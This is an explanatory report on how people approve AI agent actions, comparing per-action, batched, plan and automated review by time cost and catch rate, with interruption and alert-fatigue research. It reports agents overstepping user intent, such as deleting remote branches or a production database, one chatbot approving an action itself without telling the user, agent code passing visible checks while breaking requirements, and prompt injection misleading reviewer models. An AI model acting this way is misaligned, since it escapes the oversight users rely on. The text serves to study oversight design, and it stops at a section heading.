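# Approving AI actions one at a time or in batches: what each costs in time, attention and errors

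## What an approval request asks of a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some of these actions can do damage, so many agents stop at certain points and ask a person for permission. This is called an approval request, and the person answers it by allowing or refusing the action. The person can answer requests one at a time while the agent works, or settle many of them together through a batch, a plan or a rule made in advance.

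Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a body of code) and goes back to writing a design document. A few minutes later the agent asks to run a delete command. The programmer stops mid-sentence, reads the command, and has to notice that it deletes branches on the shared server, which colleagues may still need, as well as old copies on one laptop. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the real incident this command comes from. The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued the delete, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

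A single request like this is a small burden, but requests seldom come one at a time. One instruction to reorganise a login module can trigger dozens of them, according to Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

### The forms approval can take

| Form | Who decides | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action as it arises | The user | Just before the action | One command, message or payment |
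| Batch | The user | In one sitting, while the actions wait | Several separate actions |
| Plan | The user | Before the work starts | An intended course, without every command |
| Standing rule | The user or an administrator | In advance, sometimes by months | Every later action that fits a pattern |
| Automated review | A model, with a person for the remainder | Just before the action | One action, then the few the model passes on |
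| Inspection of finished work | The user | After the actions | The result |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers most of these. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that in Manual mode the agent stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. A looser mode lets it edit files in the working folder, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In plan mode the agent explores and writes a proposal, and ordinarily it cannot edit the source files until the user approves. The user also chooses whether to review the edits that follow one by one or send them to automated review. Standing rules, set in advance, allow particular actions, block them or require the agent to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that the user still has to judge each action covered by an "ask" rule.

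Codex, the equivalent product from OpenAI, has one setting for when the agent asks and another for who answers. It can ask before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave its sandbox (the walled-off part of the computer where it may work freely), or never. Requests go to either the user or a reviewing model. A designer should keep these two choices separate, because a decision can be handed to a model without changing when the agent stops, or made earlier by the same person.

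### What products do now

Wang and colleagues examined 59 papers, 21 products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Sixteen of the products let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may touch, fifteen ask for approval while the agent runs, and fourteen accept written policies. Boundaries tend to widen because each click on "always allow" expands them and only two products offered a way to narrow them. The survey traces the deletion of a live database by Replit's agent in July 2025 to a boundary that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task.

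By the same count, none of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that practitioners had found people more reliable. That part of their evidence was out of date within weeks. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that products from both Anthropic and OpenAI used models to review actions. In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

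Michael and Roesner's main complaint is that commercial agents go to extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail unasked. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, and in one case it created an email draft this way. Anyone measuring a workflow therefore has to log every approval decision, because the user may see prompts for only some of them.

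Twelve of the 21 research prototypes that Michael and Roesner reviewed are designed to spare users the work of setting permissions, but only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Neither survey separates requests answered in batches from those answered one at a time, so neither provides direct evidence about batching.

### Four costs

Most obviously, an approval request asks a person to read and decide, and the length of the command is a poor guide to how much work that takes. Another incident in Anthropic's log began when a user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. The command would have looked ordinary, and a reviewer would have needed to know who owned the job to judge it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a careful answer takes expertise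 in the task, foresight about side effects, and a running memory of the agent's plan and what it has already done.

The second burden is resumption, the time a person needs to get back into the interrupted task and the errors they make while doing so. In the opening case, the lost time and errors affect the design document, so the agent's logs will never show them. A team that measures only the time between a request and its answer will miss them.

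The agent waits while the person is away or deciding. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, regard this as a large loss of productivity. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, whereas automated review left three stops. How much a wait matters depends on the hour and the task. A ten-minute pause may not matter to someone with other work to do, but a request that arrives just after the user goes to bed can leave the agent idle all night.

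The person can err by approving a harmful action, which then does damage, or by refusing a harmless action that was wanted, which leaves the agent to find another route or give up.

Each form of approval distributes these burdens differently. Batching requests means the person has to return to interrupted work only once, but the agent waits longer. Approving a plan moves the reading to the start, but the approval then covers commands that nobody has seen yet. A standing rule nearly eliminates the first three burdens, but a single mistake repeats every time the rule matches. Inspecting finished work also removes the waiting, but it protects only against harm that someone can undo.

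### Catch rate, false refusals and the decision threshold

Measuring mistakes takes more than a count of errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the reviewer tries to pick out harmful cases among harmless ones from imperfect evidence. The table shows how the same reviewer might answer an invented set of 100 requests, 10 harmful and 90 harmless, in two frames of mind.

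| | Refuses only on strong suspicion | Refuses on slight suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 10) | 7 | 9 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 90) | 9 | 27 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 90% |
| False refusals, as a share of harmless requests | 10% | 30% |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses. A false refusal is a refusal of a request that was harmless and wanted. The decision threshold is the amount of suspicion the reviewer needs before refusing, and it is all that differs between the two columns. The ability to tell good from bad is the same in both. Signal detection theory expresses that ability, called sensitivity, as

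d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both columns give about 1.8. The reviewer on the right catches more only by refusing more of everything.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement, the usual measures of AI-assisted decisions, do not reveal such a shift. They can also give a useless reviewer a high score. In the example, a reviewer gets 72 answers right with the stricter threshold and 88 with the laxer one, while somebody who allows everything without reading gets 90.

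Warning a reviewer to be careful will mostly move their threshold. Raising their sensitivity requires better evidence, and according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are accessible and arrive in time. In the opening case, the cue is the word "remote". When a model reviews first, there are two thresholds to set, one for the model and one for the person, and they can require different amounts of evidence, as in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018).

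This makes approval rates hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single requests and suggests that many click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't establish it. A perfect reviewer would approve exactly 97% if 3 requests in 100 were harmful, but a reviewer could also approve 97% and miss every harmful request if only 1 in 1,000 were. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read them. However, the same button is used to ask for changes, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Only a test with known harmful requests can measure the catch rate, which was 13.6% in Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers.

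### Why scrutiny fades

"Approval fatigue" is the common name for no longer looking closely at requests after answering many of them, though tiredness is only one possible cause.

Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. *Habituation to pain* quotes the standard definition, from 2009, which excludes sensory and motor fatigue, so a well-rested programmer can still be habituated to an "Approve" button. The response recovers after time away from the stimulus, and the remedies are to show the prompt less often and to make the requests that matter look different.

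Tiredness impairs judgement of unfamiliar requests as well as familiar ones, so a new layout does little to help. A tired person needs rest or less work.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as people spend longer on a watching or searching task. The classic example is radar operators on a long watch, and the remedy is a shorter watch or a change of operator. The concept fits someone who monitors a running agent for signs of trouble better than someone who answers approval requests, because the second person is notified of each request.

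Reviewers are also subject to the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It can affect a rested reviewer in a short session with varied requests, and breaks will not prevent it. Raising the share of harmful requests the reviewer sees might help, either by filtering out harmless requests beforehand or by planting some known harmful ones.

These causes are hard to tell apart in data. Anthropic's testers caught less as their sessions grew longer, and any of the four causes could produce that pattern. Even the prevalence effect could, because people learn from each harmless request how rare the harmful ones are. A team that responds by adding breaks is assuming that the cause is one rest would fix.

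### Every action, or fewer

The first argument for approving every action is that a person can refuse a harmful one before it happens. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents can do costly or irreversible things, that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors, and that no test before release can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. Approval also leaves a record of who authorised what, which matters to organisations that have to answer for the result. However, the record shows only that someone clicked to approve an action, not whether they reviewed it carefully or were too tired to do so.

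The user had not said whether they meant "old branches" to include the remote ones, and Wang and colleagues argue that even a more capable reviewing model cannot recover information that nobody supplied. They also point out that if hostile text planted in a web page or file can mislead the agent, it may also mislead the model that checks the agent.

People who want reviewers to make fewer decisions usually start from the limits of attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines two guards. One sends a reviewer five requests. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless one the reviewer keeps clicking "approve" and lets a malicious action through. The guard that sends more requests is therefore less safe. The logic is sound, but how far it applies depends on how quickly scrutiny falls as requests accumulate, which cannot be measured by a thought experiment.

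Trębacz and colleagues point out that people find ways to avoid approval prompts. Some switch to a mode without enforced limits. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had written rules that allow any command beginning with "python", which lets through almost anything. Realistically, such users will either get a few requests or turn them off entirely.

Sending fewer requests also has a drawback. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine handles, the less practised and less informed its operators are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents. Someone who answers three requests a week may read each one closely and still have little idea what the agent was doing when it sent the request.

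The two sides disagree less about high-stakes actions than their argument suggests. Anthropic now starts most users in automated review, but still advises them to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to add friction at strategic points. Most of the disagreement is about whether a person's approval of routine requests adds any protection.

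## Counting the working time that requests take

Routine approvals take working time whether or not they add protection, and a team can measure how much. Reading the request may take less time than returning to the interrupted work. The programmer in the opening case might need a few seconds to read the delete command and a full minute to get back into the design document.

### What to log

A first estimate needs five records: how many requests arrive each day, how many seconds the person takes to decide each one, what the person is doing when each request arrives, how long they take to resume that work, and how long the agent is idle.

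Suppose an agent stops at 10:14:00. The programmer notices the request at 10:14:40, allows the action at 10:14:48, and is writing at the usual pace again by 10:15:48. The deciding time is 8 seconds, the agent's idle time is 48 seconds, and the programmer's resumption time is 60 seconds. If the log recorded only when the agent stopped and when the answer came, the deciding time would appear to be 48 seconds, six times the actual figure.

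The time until work resumes can also overstate how much working time a request takes. If the programmer had answered email for ten minutes before going back to the document, those ten minutes would still have been work. Only the slow minute after going back would be a loss, so the log has to record what the person did in between.

Laboratory researchers measure that slow part by comparing the pause before a person's first action after returning to a task with the usual pause between actions in that task. This works well for clicking buttons but is less precise for writing or programming, where someone may reread a page before typing, or type a line immediately and then delete it.

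Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, list signals that could be used to estimate how much an interruption would disrupt a developer. The signals include whether the code editor is in focus, how long the keyboard has been idle, the pace of edits, test runs, the calendar, and how often the developer has recently dismissed or deferred messages. They found no public documentation that any of the five deployed coding agents they compared makes such an estimate, so a team will probably have to collect the data itself. Collecting these signals amounts to close surveillance of an employee, and the paper suggests keeping the sensitive ones local.

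The log should record what the person was doing when each request arrived, because the working time lost varies with it. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) cite earlier research in which people took longer to resume a task if they were interrupted while their mental workload was high. A daily average would mix requests that arrived during hard thinking with those that arrived during a coffee break.

### A day with 60 requests

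The basic sum is

daily cost = requests × (deciding time + resumption cost).

At 8 seconds per request, a deciding time from Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, deciding 60 requests a day takes 8 minutes. The rest of the working time that requests take depends on how much time each interruption adds.

| Arrangement | Deciding | Leaving and resuming other work | Total |
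|---|---|---|---|
| Stream, 60 seconds to resume | 8 min | 60 min | 68 min |
| Stream, 5 seconds to resume | 8 min | 5 min | 13 min |
| Four sittings, 5 minutes each to enter and leave | 8 min | 20 min | 28 min |

The five minutes per sitting are an assumption. They cover putting other work away, recalling what the agents were doing, and then returning to the other work.

Deciding takes the same 8 minutes in every row, so it does not affect which arrangement is cheapest. Batching saves the person time when

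requests × resumption cost > sittings × cost per sitting.

On a busy day with 60 requests, answering each one at once takes as much working time as batching them into four five-minute sittings if the person needs 20 seconds to resume work after each interruption. On a quiet day with 15 requests and the same four sittings, the break-even point is 80 seconds. Someone who loses a minute per request would therefore save time by batching on the busy day and answering at once on the quiet one.

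The formula also counts every request as a separate interruption, which overstates the time lost when requests come in bursts. Three requests that arrive together interrupt the person once. If the 60 requests came in 20 bursts of three, a 60-second resumption time would add 20 minutes instead of 60, and the stream would take 28 minutes, the same as the four sittings. A better formula would multiply the resumption time by the number of times the person left other work.

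The agent's idle time should be counted separately from the person's time, because an hour of each costs a different amount. If requests arrive evenly and the sittings are two hours apart, each request waits an hour on average, for a total of 60 hours a day. Batching also assumes that an agent can set a blocked action aside and work on something else, or that many agents are running, since a single agent that stops at every request would get only four answers a day.

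### How many requests people get

The figure of 60 requests a day is made up, and the published counts don't help much in replacing it. OpenAI's snapshot of 720 stops in 10,000 actions is the best of them because it comes from real work. At that rate, 60 requests correspond to about 830 actions. A team can use this rate only if it knows how many actions its own agents take in a day and works under similar rules.

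*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that its approval designs produced an average of 0.75 prompts per task over 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and between 0.3 and 1.6 depending on the group of tasks. At the average rate, a person would have to assign 80 such tasks to receive 60 requests. However, the approvers were simulated, and benchmark tasks may be tidier than everyday work.

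*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and the files they work on. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, such users accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. That number is an impression, and it comes from people who had reason to find the prompts unbearable.

Nobody seems to have published logged counts of how many approval requests ordinary users get per session. A team can get its own count from a week of logs. That count is more useful at first than a precise estimate of the time per decision, because the difference between one request per task and hundreds per session affects the total more than any likely error in that estimate.

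### Experiments on short interruptions

In the laboratory, resuming a simple task after an interruption takes very little extra time. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) had twelve students program a simulated video recorder by clicking its buttons. Every few seconds the recorder vanished, and the students had to follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average. Clicks in uninterrupted trials were 0.95 seconds apart, so resuming added about 0.6 seconds per interruption.

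A second experiment stretched the interruptions to nearly a minute. The results fitted a logarithmic curve closely:

resumption time (seconds) = 1.03 + 0.19 × ln(length of interruption in seconds).

The curve gives a resumption time of 1.4 seconds after an 8-second interruption and 1.8 seconds after a 58-second one. Most of the rise comes early, and the curve levels off after roughly 15 to 25 seconds. Hurrying an approval decision therefore does little to protect the interrupted work. Someone who reads a request for 30 seconds instead of 8 spends 22 more seconds reading, but by this curve needs only another quarter of a second to resume.

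People also took longer to resume their work after harder interruptions. In a third experiment by Monk and colleagues, one group saw a blank screen during the interruption and resumed in 1.3 seconds. A second group did the aeroplane task and took 1.6 seconds. A third heard a stream of letters, judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet, and took 1.8 seconds. The letter group also resumed at the wrong step about 6% of the time, against 1% to 2% in the other groups. Reading an unfamiliar command is probably more like the letter task than the blank screen, because it makes the other work hard to keep in mind.

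Interruptions can cause errors as well as take time, because people can return quickly to the wrong place in a task. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested this with 300 students, who repeated a cycle of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step required a simple choice about characters on the screen, such as whether one was red or yellow, and the screen didn't show which step came next. About every six steps, the students had to type a short code before going on.

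| Interruption | Wrong step, first action afterwards | Wrong step, later actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 seconds (two characters) | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| 4.4 seconds (four characters) | 5.8% | 1.8% |

The shorter interruption doubled these sequence errors and the longer one tripled them. The effect was gone by the second action. Students who chose the right step made no more mistakes than usual in carrying it out. Their first response took 0.3 seconds longer than later ones after the longer interruption and no longer than usual after the shorter one, so a log of response times would have shown little sign of a problem.

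If those rates carried over to 60 requests a day, they would add one or two misplaced steps. If each took ten minutes to find and repair, the repairs would take 14 to 24 minutes, longer than deciding on all the requests. The experiment is a poor model of working on a design document, because the last sentence is still on the screen, but a better model of following a release checklist from memory.

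Many people are making a judgement of their own when they have to answer an approval request. The closest study to this case is Nicholas and Cohen (2016), *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, in which 159 students chose among four gambles and had to click on cells to uncover the possible winnings. On half the trials, they were interrupted for 8 seconds with multiplication problems or rotated letters. Interrupted decisions appear to have taken about two seconds longer, not counting the interruption itself. Students looked at some cells again, and many went back to the top-left corner where they usually began, though they did not start over completely. The interruptions did not make their choices worse.

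All these tasks are short, and an office task of about 20 minutes gave a more surprising result. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people to answer a set of emails while a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes with questions by telephone or instant message. Excluding the interruptions, the emails took 20.3 to 20.6 minutes, compared with 22.8 minutes for people who were not interrupted. Interrupted participants made no more errors and wrote slightly shorter messages, but they rated their stress at over 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 7 without interruptions.

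Taken at face value, interruptions in that experiment reduced the time people spent on the main task. The researchers attribute this to people working faster to make up for the time they expected to lose. It is unknown whether anyone can keep this up for a whole day, and a team that compares only finishing times could mistake strain for efficiency. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that approval prompts hardly distract people when they concern the same project. Questions on the same subject as the emails affected the work as much as unrelated questions about hot dogs for the company party.

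### The memory-for-goals account

The usual explanation for these results is memory for goals, a theory that Altmann and Trafton published in 2002. A goal can be as small as clicking the next button. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, which is higher if the person has used the goal recently or often, and the person acts on the most active goal. When a request arrives, the suspended goal begins to fade while older goals continue to interfere with it. On returning, the person has to retrieve the suspended goal. The more it has faded, the longer this takes and the more likely the person is to retrieve a different goal instead.

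This explains most of what Monk and colleagues found. Activation drops quickly at first and then slowly, which produces the logarithmic curve. A demanding interruption causes a longer delay because it prevents rehearsal, the quick mental reminders that keep a goal active. Even a blank screen caused some delay, and the delay grew with time, so rehearsal does not completely stop the fading.

Fading alone cannot explain the UNRAVEL errors. The 2.8-second interruption took no longer than an ordinary step of the task, and students who kept working on the task for that long seldom lost their place. Altmann and colleagues therefore add a second mechanism, in which attending to one step also primes the next. An interruption moves attention elsewhere and stops the priming, so the next step no longer comes to mind more readily than the others.

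In both versions, visible cues such as a cursor blinking after the last typed word help, because they remind the person of the goal without a search through memory. A permission dialog that covers the document, or opens a terminal on top of it, hides the cue just when the person needs it. Designers can reduce the time it takes to resume by leaving the interrupted work on the screen exactly as it was.

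### Where "23 minutes" comes from

People who argue against interruptions often say that it takes 23 minutes to recover from one. The figure comes from a Gallup interview with Gloria Mark, a workplace interruptions expert at the University of California, Irvine. The News & Advance dates the interview to 2006. Mark's team had shadowed 36 office workers for three days and timed what they did. The workers resumed 81.9% of their interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds.

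The 23 minutes is the time until people went back to the task, not time they spent struggling to concentrate. Mark explained that they typically worked on about two other things in between. A short *Forbes* summary on the website of UC Irvine, Mark's own university, changes the finding to "over 23 minutes to fully regain focus". Others attribute the number to *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, which does not contain it.

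*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an earlier report on the research, covers 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided computing and accounting services to financial firms. They resumed 77.2% of interrupted work the same day, on average after 25 minutes 26 seconds and 2.26 other pieces of work. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so a few very long gaps must have pulled the average up. The interviews show some real losses. One worker, for example, described forgetting what he had been testing and running the same test again.

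An 8-second approval also differs in kind from most of the events in the study. In the Gallup interview, Mark excluded interruptions of two minutes or less from one of the calculations, reasoning that people should be able to return to their work after them.

Evidence on programmers suggests longer recovery times than in laboratory studies, but it is harder to assess. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite work by Meyer and colleagues that puts recovery from on-screen interruptions at 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture and security. Altmann and colleagues list a 2010 study of intensive care nurses among those that found people resumed more slowly but made no more errors, the reverse of their own result. They suggest that people in richer surroundings can take time to work out where they were, so they resume more slowly but at the right place.

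Putting these figures into the formula shows which of them could apply to every request.

| Resumption cost | Source of the figure | Total for 60 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | Clicking buttons, Monk and colleagues | 8.6 minutes |
| About 2 seconds | Choosing gambles, Nicholas and Cohen | 10 minutes |
| 20 seconds | Equal to four five-minute sittings | 28 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Fixing bugs, cited by Bui and Evangelopoulos | 10 hours 8 minutes |
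| 23 minutes 15 seconds | Time until work resumed, Gallup interview | 23 hours 23 minutes |

The bottom two rows make no sense as daily totals. Sixty requests spread evenly over an eight-hour day come eight minutes apart, so the next one arrives before a ten-minute recovery is over, and the losses cannot simply be added up. The bug-fixing figure may still be right for a single interruption. If it is, a developer who receives 60 requests this way never fully gets back into the bug, and the hard work does not get done that day.

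None of these studies measured approval requests. Answering at once takes far less working time according to the laboratory figures, but batching takes far less according to the figures for programmers, and the break-even point of 20 seconds falls between the two sets of figures. A team therefore needs to measure how long its own members take to resume work after a request. Preferably, it would choose at random which mornings they answer requests as they arrive and which mornings they answer them in batches, then compare the work finished, the errors in it and how strained people felt.

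### When the person is only waiting

Sometimes the person has no other work to interrupt and just waits a minute or two while the agent carries out an instruction. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied these short waits in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, first interviewing twelve people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though this tended to feel like wasted time, and eleven had used waits to switch to other work. Nobody could plan around the waits, because a task might finish in seconds or take far longer.

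The researchers then asked 16 employees of a large technology company to make short videos or build small web tools with agents. Each person worked once with the ordinary interface and once with Sidecar, a second chat panel beside the agent's own where the user could ask about the work in progress and draft the next instruction. The logs cover 119 waits, with a median length of 76 seconds in the ordinary interface and 72 seconds with Sidecar. People left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits with the ordinary interface and 7 of 63 with Sidecar. They were away for 35% of the waiting time with the ordinary interface and 13% with Sidecar.

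If the person is still watching when a request arrives, it takes little more than the time needed to decide. If the 60 requests in the example divided in the same way as the waits in the ordinary interface, about 28 would reach someone who had gone elsewhere. With 60 seconds added for each of those, the day's total would be 36 minutes instead of 68. This estimate is rough because the study logged waits, not approval requests. An open tab also doesn't guarantee attention. One participant stayed on the tab to keep the agent in view, but picked up a phone.

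The formula omits the time that people who left the agent spent checking on it. Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent differs from an ordinary interruption, in which a person switches to another task and then returns. An agent may finish, stall or ask for something at any moment, so people keep part of their attention on it while doing the other task. Six of the 16 participants described having to break off a side task to check on the agent. If someone checks an agent 40 times a day, finds nothing to answer and loses 15 seconds each time, they lose 10 minutes, more than the 8 minutes spent deciding. A log should therefore include visits to the agent's window when no request was waiting.

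When participants used Sidecar to fill the wait with related work, their median rating for fragmented attention fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. But their rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5, partly because they had to work out how the panel's suggestions related to what the agent was doing.

Batching makes little sense for a person who is only waiting for requests. They have no other work to interrupt, so holding a request for a later batch saves them no time getting back into that work, and it leaves both the person and the agent idle.

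## Testing whether people still catch harmful requests

Time spent on approval requests prevents harm only if the reviewer refuses the harmful ones, and the approval rate hardly depends on whether they do. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones, the approval rate is 97.1% when the reviewer approves every harmful request and 97.0% when they refuse them all. A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

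Asking reviewers how sure they are doesn't help much either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the visible checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The programmers missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

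The alternative is to plant requests that are known to be harmful and count how many the reviewers refuse.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

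The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how many commands only the testers refused and how many only the review blocked. The number that both stopped and the number that both allowed can be calculated from these figures.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
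|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every command to pass both the model and the tester would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone. About one dangerous command in ten got past both. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts lead people to click "OK", but pointed to the 11% that automated review let through.

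Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share that automated review blocked did not change with session length.

With 1,053 testers, the 95% interval around 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain a result this low. The uncertainty is in how well the test represents ordinary work.

### Doubts about the test

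The testers faced no consequences for approving a bad command. They were working in somebody else's sandbox and were paid either way, whereas a programmer who deletes a colleague's branches has to explain it the next day. Some testers may also have reasoned, correctly, that a research vendor would not let them destroy anything.

Research on browser warnings gives an idea of how much this could matter. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 experiment in which 57 people met a security warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53% clicked through it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In later laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of people clicked through a Firefox warning, compared with 33% of warnings in ordinary use. Mozilla had changed the wording in between, so the laboratory setting does not explain the whole gap. If it did, people would heed such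 warnings 1.5 to 3.4 times as often in ordinary use as in the laboratory. Applying the same ratio to Anthropic's testers would raise their catch rate to somewhere between 20% and 46%, so they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

People may not pay attention even when the stakes are real. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that airport screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives in an undercover operation.

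Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under automated review. The sessions were real work with real stakes, but users chose their own mode rather than being randomly assigned one, and people who prefer manual approval may do riskier work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

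Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average is reliable but doesn't show how testers differ. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads everything and the rest read nothing, or that every tester has a one-in-seven chance of noticing any given command. A team should find out who its careful readers are in the first case, and change the workflow for everyone in the second.

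The fall from 17% to 5% is the weakest part of the result. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts that came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in that group.

The company was also comparing its own product with the alternative, in an announcement that made the product the default. The announcement does not list the commands, and a different selection could have favoured either side. The test has no false refusal rate for the testers or the model, so a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these objections to make it plausible that the testers were reading carefully.

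Two other experiments found higher catch rates with different tasks.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How common it was | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A silent defect in code | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | An action outside the assigned task | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

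In the last of these, Yan asked people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of email, purchases and files. Those who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 actions that the user had not asked for. They had judged eight example actions beforehand, had no other work to do, and could expect a problem in more than a third of the requests. Anthropic's testers had a coding job to finish and saw one dangerous prompt among dozens. The tests differ in too many ways to tell which of these conditions mattered, but a team should not assume that the 13.6% figure holds in other settings.

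### Habituation to repeated prompts

Habituation is the usual explanation for low catch rates, and it can set in quickly with security messages. In one experiment summarised in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in brain imaging. The brain's response to an image weakens when the image is repeated, and this also happens with computer warnings.

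Shorter viewing times are not in themselves a failure, because people need less time to recognise a message they already know. The danger comes when an unusual request looks like a usual one. According to research by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, cited in *When information security depends on font size*, a person may even be habituated to a warning they have never seen, because it resembles familiar notifications. Anthropic's testers could have brought this habit with them from years of clicking through dialogs, so they may already have been habituated at the first prompt of the session.

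Records from primary care clinics offer a longer view. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of computer alerts to 112 clinicians in and around New York. The records held nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. (Here acceptance means following the advice, so a dismissed alert corresponds to an approval given without thought.)

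Clinicians who received one more reminder per patient visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. If habituation were the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders over months and found that only one showed this pattern. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

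Six reminders are few, and another study that Ancker and colleagues cite found that responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The comparison between clinicians also has a weakness, because those who get more reminders have sicker patients and less time for each. Still, the comparison suggests that getting many uninformative alerts does more harm than how long any one alert has been in use. If the same holds for an agent's approval prompts, removing repeated prompts would help more than redesigning the dialog every few months.

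### A sensible response to rare harm

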